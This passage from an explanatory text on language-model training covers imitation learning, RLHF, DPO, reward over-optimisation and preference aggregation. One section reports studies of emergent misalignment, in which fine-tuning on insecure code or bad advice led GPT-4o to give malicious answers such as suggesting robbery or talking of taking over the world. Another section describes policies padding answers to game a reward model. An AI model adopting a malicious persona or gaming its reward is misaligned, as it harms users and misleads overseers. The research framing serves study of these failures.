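The gains depended on how the program turned the network's probabilities into moves. At a *temperature* of 1, it picks each move with the probability the network gives it. As the temperature approaches zero, it always plays the most likely move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest are split evenly among six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, an accurate copy of these players also finds the best move 40% of the time. Near zero, the copy plays the best move every time, as if the players had voted on it, because only 10% of them make any one mistake.

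Lowering the temperature to nearly zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions in which a bad move would have badly hurt the player's chances.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a copy sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best teacher. With unlimited data, the copy reproduces the average of its teachers, which cannot be better than the best of them. The proof assumes that every teacher is equally likely to supply the example for a given situation. But if people mostly write about what they know, a copy might combine their strengths and do better than any one of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this skill selection.

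Voting fails when many players make the same mistake. If 45% of players fall into the same trap and 40% find the best move, lowering the temperature cuts the copy's success in that position from 40% to zero. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety limited the network trained on players rated up to 1500. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but random errors alone don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. The team's measurements fit this explanation, since moves varied less in the datasets that included stronger players.

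A copied policy can outperform the players it imitates, but in these experiments it did so only by removing their scattered mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence that it finds solutions beyond a human expert. (Learning from ranked demonstrations is a different way to outperform poor demonstrators.) The training also did not refer to winning. Voting improved the play because most players were trying to win and made different errors, and the same procedure would reinforce a misconception that most players share.

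### When narrow examples change behaviour elsewhere

Demonstrations on one subject can change how a language model behaves on many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of those answers were about killing people or taking over the world. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) put the rate of malicious answers at 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting, and at 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

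*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues did not see the effect in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code presented as educational. The second control suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than its flaws.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct answers on the same subjects did not cause it. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. A language model wrote all the training examples in these experiments. With data written by people, the effect appeared only if the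 model was already slightly misaligned before fine-tuning or had become slightly incoherent after it.

Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein found it again in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two random seeds. Only two models were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code with both seeds, and both had over 200 billion parameters. Three others showed the effect with one seed. Bad advice may be a stronger trigger. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively, when prompted on other subjects. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the questions and scoring differ.

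### Why the change might spread

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. On this account, the model can already write as many kinds of author, and training on bad examples makes it more likely to write as a malicious one.

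A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a malicious author is ten times as likely as an honest one to write a given insecure answer. If the odds that the author is malicious start at one to a million, six such answers make a malicious author and an honest one equally likely. Honest and malicious authors are about equally likely to write an insecure example for a security class, so such an example leaves the odds unchanged. Fine-tuning does not perform this calculation, but it adjusts the model to make all the examples more probable, and shifting the model towards writing as a malicious author does that.

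The educational control may be less clear-cut than it first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which educational examples also raised misalignment above the original level. In the paper's own tests, misalignment rates did not differ consistently between educational and ordinary insecure code.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. In support of this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, although they caution that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. But when Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the standard version.

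Training on harmless examples may also lead a model to give misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports misaligned answer rates of 5.9% after training on harmless aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on harmless scatological ones, compared with 4.0% in another team's test with misaligned code. All these rates are low, so small differences in scoring could matter.

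Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that some of the pattern exists before fine-tuning, but does not show whether the cause is a persona or weakened safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that each explanation rests on different data, models and training methods, so nobody has been able to test them against one another. It proposes a benchmark that pairs each harmful dataset with a matching harmless one.

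Developers can reduce this misalignment without knowing its cause. One way is to mix ordinary conversation into the fine-tuning data. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), it made up half of the data, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Stopping early can also work, because misalignment tends to appear after the model has learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs that Schreiber and Goldstein examined, stopping before it appeared preserved at least 90% of the skill. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training on about 200 harmless examples.

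A model may keep an unwanted tendency even after training has suppressed the behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein discuss one method of suppression, inoculation prompting, which changes the training data. It cut the rate of unwanted behaviour in one model from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could still bring much of it back.

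## Learning a reward from comparisons

Imitation needs someone who can demonstrate the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nobody can demonstrate this by setting the force at each of the robot's joints from moment to moment, and it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip. But almost anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip.

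Similarly, people can often tell which of two poems is better even when they couldn't have written either, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models. A judge only has to recognise a good result, not produce the whole series of good actions that a demonstration requires.

Comparisons also tend to be more consistent than marks out of ten, because people don't have to keep a fixed scale in mind. Christiano and colleagues chose them for this reason. But judges still have to understand what they see. In the Atari game Q*bert, the system never learned to beat the first level from human comparisons, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

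### From choices to scores

Noisy rationality gives the probability of choosing an option from any number of alternatives. With only two options, A and B, the rule becomes:

P(A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βR(A)) gives:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)])) = σ(β[R(A) − R(B)])

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Chess ratings work much like this, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Choices alone cannot determine β, so researchers usually set it to 1.

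Suppose people choose A over B in 70 of 100 comparisons. The learner looks for the reward gap, d = R(A) − R(B), that makes this record most probable. It does so by minimising:

L(d) = −70 ln σ(d) − 30 ln σ(−d)

The loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, the same gap as between the two roads to the café. Even with 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the gap still runs from roughly 0.42 to 1.27.

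The learner finds only the difference between rewards, so rewards of 0.85 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 100.85 and 100. With language models, people usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt can have a different arbitrary offset. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

The scores also predict choices between options that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 0.85 and B leads C by 0.85, then A leads C by 1.69, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C about 84% of the time. But real preferences can be circular, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if different qualities stand out in each comparison. If each option won 70% of the time against the next one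 in this circle, the best-fitting scores would all be equal, and the model would wrongly predict a 50:50 split for every pair.

### Learning from short clips

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. A policy controlled the robot or played the game, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase the predicted reward. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour. A reward network learned to predict these choices, using the total predicted reward over each clip as that clip's value in the Bradley–Terry formula.

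They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of choosing the worse clip never falls below 5%. Under the plain formula, this probability falls towards zero as the gap in reward grows, so a single mistaken answer could strongly distort the rewards.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons gave results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward function. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and giving that feedback took them between 30 minutes and five hours per task. The robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

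When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward network had been trained on early clips that showed only part of good play. The remedy, as with DAgger, was to keep collecting human feedback on the current policy's behaviour.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

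Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed instructions better. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded as follows:

1. The contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned from them by supervised fine-tuning, using about 13,000 prompts. The result was the starting model, π_ref.
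2. Models trained in this way wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts.
3. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.
4. A *reward model* learned to predict the rankings. It was a copy of a fine-tuned language model, altered to produce a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y.
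5. The starting model then answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

In step 4, training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs, where y_w is the answer the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one:

L(r) = −average of ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

In step 5, training seeks a policy π that maximises:

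E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference used in on-policy distillation. If the new policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the penalty for that answer is λ ln 10, or about 2.3λ. (Papers usually write β for λ, but this is not the β of noisy rationality.) The penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on and helps preserve variety.

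Developers can repeat steps 2 to 5 with answers from the new policy, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from models that had been fine-tuned only with supervised learning. Ouyang and colleagues mixed some ordinary text prediction into the last step because RLHF had lowered performance on several standard language tests.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Pairs of contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so a substantial share of the data was noise or disagreement. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and were only slightly less accurate, at 69.6%, for other contractors.

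These figures measure what contractors chose. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what each user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences may sometimes have been wrong.

### Direct preference optimisation

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy is:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, rearrange the equation to give the reward:

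r(y) = λ ln [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + λ ln Z

Substituting this into the objective gives λ ln Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

The solution has the same form as noisy rationality, except that it also weights each answer by its probability under the starting model. Suppose that model can give only answers A and B, with equal probability, and A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's. At λ = 1 the best policy gives A 70% of the time, which matches the share of people who chose it. At λ = 0.5 it gives A about 84% of the time, and at λ = 0.1 more than 99.9%. A weak penalty can therefore make the policy almost always give the answer that a modest majority preferred, even if the other 30% had good reasons for their choice.

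Calculating π* directly is impractical, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid calculating it. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and the term λ ln Z is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

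L(π) = −average of ln σ(λ ln [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − λ ln [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The language model can compute every probability in the formula, so training resembles supervised fine-tuning on pairs of answers. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. In the example with 70 choices out of 100, DPO produces the same policies as RLHF, which give A a probability of 70% at λ = 1 and 84% at λ = 0.5.

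DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model and without generating new answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's main advantages. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In their tests, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than RLHF, and it matched or improved the quality of summaries and single-turn dialogue replies.

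The two methods have the same solution in theory but can behave differently on real data. Suppose A and B have been compared only once, and A won. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, so training pushes B's probability towards zero whatever the value of λ. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO enforces the penalty only at the exact solution, not during training, which makes overfitting easier. One variant, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logarithm with a squared error, so training widens the gap only to a fixed size.

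DPO also controls only the relative probability of the two answers. If the preferred answer's probability falls by half and the other's falls by 90%, the ratio between them grows fivefold and the loss goes down. The lost probability must go to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has judged. Raheja and Pochhi list this problem, called likelihood displacement, among the failures caused by relying on a fixed dataset.

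### Answers missing from the data

How much this matters depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the compared answers represent those a policy might write. Raheja and Pochhi measure it by the following average, taken over the policy's own answers:

E[π(y | x) / μ(y | x)]

Here μ is the probability of an answer under the process that produced the data. For a policy that always gives the same answer, the measure is 100 if that answer makes up 1% of the data, and infinite if it never appears.

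Raheja and Pochhi report a proof by Song and colleagues that DPO and similar methods need good coverage of every possible policy to be sure of finding the best one. Reinforcement learning that generates new answers during training needs good coverage only of the best policy. DPO gets no direct evidence about answers missing from its fixed dataset, while reinforcement learning can try such answers, score them and adjust. Raheja and Pochhi say this explains why RLHF has outperformed DPO when the comparisons lacked variety.

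No practical dataset covers all possible text, so DPO rarely has this guarantee. One solution is to run DPO in rounds, with people comparing answers from the latest policy each time. Another, called HyPO, trains on the fixed comparisons but uses newly generated answers to calculate the penalty. Reinforcement learning has a related problem, because new answers help only if the reward model can score them accurately.

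### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates people's judgements. If contractors slightly favour long answers, for example, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. The policy may at first raise its score by writing more complete answers, but later it may do so by padding them. Its score then keeps rising while its answers get worse. This is *over-optimisation*, a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

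Measuring this effect precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. As they optimised policies against the smaller models, the gold model's score first rose and then fell.

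They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Two formulas described the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The distance d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score rises from 0.83 for the best of 10 answers to 1.00 for the best of 100, then falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

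Larger reward models and more data both raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Strengthening the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, because it did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

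Random noise explains part of the pattern. Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 units above average is then, on average, only 1 unit above average in true quality, because selecting for high scores favours lucky errors as much as real quality. But this noise alone would never make quality fall as scores rise, so the reward models must also have erred in some other way, perhaps by making larger errors on unusual answers.

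DPO leaves out the reward model but still over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging how often their answers beat human-written ones. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

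Gao and colleagues found that the amount of data had a less regular effect than the size of the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula that includes the amount of data and is based on a theoretical limit on the true quality that optimisation can achieve. They tested it using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it still fit the results when they changed the model sizes, the noise and the method of optimisation. A developer could use such a formula to decide whether to collect more comparisons or to optimise less.

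All three studies used a language model as the judge of true quality. They show what happens when one model imperfectly learns another's judgements, but they can't detect errors that both models share. If the gold model also overrates long answers, the scores it gives will keep rising as the answers fill with padding.

Developers often assess a reward model by how well it predicts choices in a test set. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the reward model is itself a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal prediction error hold up equally well under optimisation, but a standard test set contains few of the odd answers that heavy optimisation produces.

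### Whether people judge results or conduct

When people compare two clips of an unfinished task, they may be judging the results so far or how well the robot is acting. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge each clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards earned in it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people usually judge how close the robot's actions are to the best possible ones.

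In one of their examples, a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Each clip has a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts a 50:50 split, although most people would surely prefer the first. In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has lost points so far, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car about to crash.

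Knox and colleagues propose *regret* as the measure instead. If V*(s) is the highest return anyone can expect from state s, and each action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip is:

regret = V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)]

Suppose the first state is ten steps from the goal, so that V* is −10. Two steps towards the goal lose 2 points and leave 8 steps to go, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. Two steps away lose 2 points and leave 12 steps to go, so the regret is 4. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model with regret in place of reward, they choose the clip that moves towards the goal about 98% of the time.

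To compare the two theories, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid. Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned using the regret model led to better policies.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best conduct, which is less likely in fields they know little about. It also assumes that they ignore luck. People who see a clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning may prefer it because of the win, or may call the purchase a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by results or by conduct, depending on their instructions and how the clips are presented.

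### The cost of misreading a comparison

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if people judge conduct but the learner assumes they judge results. The learner then ends up with a different quantity, the *optimal advantage*:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, but both have a true reward of −1.

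If the learner recovers the advantages exactly, the mistake does little harm. The best available total from any state is 0, and only the best actions achieve it, so a policy that maximises the total behaves correctly. Learning can even be faster than with the true reward, because the learner can tell which action is best from the immediate reward alone. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the standard method works so well despite its poor model of people.

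Real estimates contain errors, and the arbitrary offset can then do harm. Adding 2 to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. But in the example it changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, so the robot does best by never reaching the goal. The learned advantages have the same weakness. The robot will circle forever if it can find a loop with a positive total, and if every loop has a negative total, it will finish as soon as it can, even when finishing is a bad idea.

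Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated preferences. They compared policies that treated the learned numbers as rewards with policies that took the action with the highest number. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference matched the prediction about circles.

Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks, because an ending can reveal something about the goal. Another option is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step. This brings the best advantage in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. The learner could also subtract the highest value in each state, but Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the best policy if people had actually judged results.

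Mistaking advantages for rewards also weakens the main argument for learning a reward function, which is that the function still applies when circumstances change. The advantage of a turn depends on where the roads lead. If the short road to the café closes, a penalty for each minute of walking can still be used to find the best remaining route, but the old advantages are still highest for the turns that lead to the closed road.

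In RLHF for chatbots, the training procedure is the same whether the scores are read as rewards or as advantages. Developers usually treat each answer as a complete task and ignore its effect on the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, since a clarifying question may help only in later turns. If the scores are advantages, the contractors have already taken later turns into account in their judgements, and choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. The difference would matter if developers trained a chatbot to maximise its total score over a whole conversation. The chatbot would then have an incentive to prolong the conversation if an offset made most scores positive, or to end it early if an offset made most of them negative.

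## Individual users and pooled preferences

InstructGPT's reward model treated disagreement between contractors as noise, but some disagreement arises because people want different things. If one user likes short answers and another likes detail, neither is mistaken, yet a single score for each answer can't reflect both preferences.

### What a pooled reward model learns

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing or what instructions they were given. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns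 to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users but badly harms those who need the money.

Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 2 units and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value B at 10 units and A at 0. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, people in the larger group pick A 88% of the time, and people in the smaller group almost never do. A therefore wins 0.6 × 0.88, or about 53%, of all comparisons, and a pooled reward model scores it about 0.11 higher than B. But giving everyone A produces an average benefit of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units, while giving everyone B produces 0.4 × 10 = 4 units. With a weak penalty, optimisation can turn the small difference in score into a policy that almost always gives A.

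These averages assume that benefits can be compared across people, so that one person's 10 units are five times another's 2. Choices alone cannot establish this, since someone with 10 units at stake and β = 1 chooses exactly like someone with 1 unit at stake and β = 10.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and every pair equally common, a pooled reward model ranks options by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule:

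BC(a) = average over the other options b of P(a beats b)

P(a beats b) is the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins. A strong preference influences this share only a little more than a moderate one, because nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time. In the example, a preference five times as strong raises the chance of choosing the better answer only from 88% to almost 100%.

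The Borda count also differs from majority rule. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses without error. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7. B comes first, although most people prefer A to B. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have come first.

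Pooling does less harm when people's differences resemble random noise. If each option's value varies around its average in the same way, and independently of the other options, the Borda count usually gives the same ranking as average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons with hidden context, however many it has. They add that giving little weight to strong preferences can be good or bad, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. (The Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences.)

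Pooling users' preferences preserves the criteria they all share. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) considers users with different goals who all object to unsafe behaviour. If this objection outweighs any difference in their goals, a pooled reward model with unlimited data scores every safe course of action above every unsafe one. A group that supplies a large enough share of the data determines the rest of the ranking. In simulated running tasks where one type of user supplied ten times as much data as the others, the reward model scored safe runs above unsafe ones but overrated the speed or direction that type preferred.

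### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use *distortion* to measure the loss from pooling. They put every user's benefits on a scale from 0 to 1 and divide the best achievable average benefit by the learned policy's average benefit. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all possible populations, given unlimited data. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. In the two-answer example, always giving A produces a ratio of 4/1.2, or about 3.3.

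If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This bound is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large, so reliable choosers make the problem harder. When choices are noisy, how often people pick an answer shows how strongly they prefer it. At β = 0.1, the larger group in the example picks A only 55% of the time, while the smaller group picks B 73% of the time. B then wins about 56% of all comparisons, so the pooled model ranks the two answers correctly.

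Gölz and colleagues proved the bound by constructing populations whose comparisons contain no useful information. Suppose 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. Suppose also that people choose the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, which means β is about 4.6. Every pair of answers then splits almost exactly 50:50, so the special answer cannot be identified from the data. Yet the special answer has an average benefit of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for any other.

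One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this bound. It uses the comparisons directly, without first turning them into scores, and looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. For large β, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Method | Distortion if any policy is allowed | Distortion if the policy must stay near the starting model |
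|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β, at most about β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |

At β = 4.6, Nash learning has a distortion of about 2.3, so it delivers at least 43% of the best achievable average benefit. RLHF can do much worse because its scores fit common comparisons at the expense of rare ones. Suppose people have compared answers A and B almost entirely with a popular answer C. The scores may then rank A and B in the wrong order, which does no harm while the policy can choose C. But if the starting model almost never gives C, the policy has to choose between A and B and can pick the far worse one. If the compared answers are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

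These are worst cases, and this one requires the compared answers to differ greatly from those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two sets of answers match. Nash learning does not fix the two-answer example either. If it can choose any policy, it also gives everyone A, because A wins 53% of comparisons.

### Giving different users different answers

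A system that gives each user in the example their preferred answer produces an average benefit of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 units. A perfect pooled system, which gives everyone B, produces an average of 4. This is the main argument for personalisation, and it doesn't depend on comparing benefits across people, since everyone gets the answer they like best.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested a version of this idea with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. Their method learns one policy for the whole population and one for each of several overlapping groups, based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. It gives each person a mixture of the policies for the groups they belong to.

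For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning on the pooled data. Picking a coffee at random gave 1.12. The pooled methods raised the average benefit across the population but left several groups worse off than a random choice would have. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups after looking at some of the ratings, so other groups might gain less.

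Users can also be grouped by their choices. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, describe an algorithm that fits one reward model per group and assigns each user to the group whose model best predicts their choices. In a preliminary test, they divided 21 people who had compared text summaries into two groups by the similarity of their preferences. The two groups' models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly and a pooled model predicted 52.1%, all barely better than guessing.

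### Inferring a user vector from a few choices

Instead of assigning people to fixed groups, a system can represent each user by a list of numbers, z, called a user vector. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer this vector from a handful of comparisons. Their method needs no demographic information and works as follows:

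1. The developer collects several comparisons from each of many users and records which ones came from the same person.
2. A network called the encoder reads some of one user's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution over possible vectors, q(z | choices). A wide distribution means that the choices leave much uncertain.
3. The program draws a vector z from this distribution. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so the score r(y, z) of an answer y depends on the user.
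4. Training adjusts both networks to predict the user's choices, by minimising the loss below.
5. The program replaces each raw score with the average probability that this user would choose the answer over the others in the data. Raw scores can have very different scales for different users, which makes the next step harder.
6. Reinforcement learning trains a single policy that also takes z as an input. It draws many different vectors and rewards the policy according to each one.
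7. A new user answers a few questions, the encoder infers z, and the policy acts on it without further training.

For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss in step 4 is:

L = −ln σ(r(y_w, z) − r(y_l, z)) + KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with a user vector added. In the second, p(z) is the distribution assumed for a user who has made no choices yet. This term penalises the encoder for moving far from p(z), so the encoder moves far only when that improves its predictions.

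In the two-answer example, a few choices can be enough to identify a new user's likely group. Before she chooses, the probability that she belongs to the smaller group is 40%. If she picks B, it rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.12), or about 85%. A second choice of the same kind, in a similar comparison, raises it to about 98%. Her answer to a question on which both groups agree would not change the probability. Poddar and colleagues therefore select the questions expected to reveal most about z. In simulated control tasks, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

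They also tested reward models for text on simulated users. When one user preferred the more helpful answer and another the more honest one, a pooled model built on the small language model GPT-2 predicted 50% of choices correctly, and the personalised model predicted 75%. The data excluded pairs on which the two users agreed, so the pooled model had little to learn. With four types of user, who agreed on some pairs, the gap narrowed to 53% for the pooled model and 61% for the personalised one. Real users are also less consistent than simulated ones.

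### Testing reward models on personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question came with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one meant to avoid them. A reward model passes an item if it scores the first answer higher.

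Human raters checked that the answers differed mainly in how well they suited the user. On a scale from 1 to 5, the matching answers averaged at least 4.8 on the personal criteria, while the others averaged about 1.5. Both kinds scored well on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the matching answers scored somewhat higher, at about 4.9 to 5.0 compared with 4.3 to 4.7.

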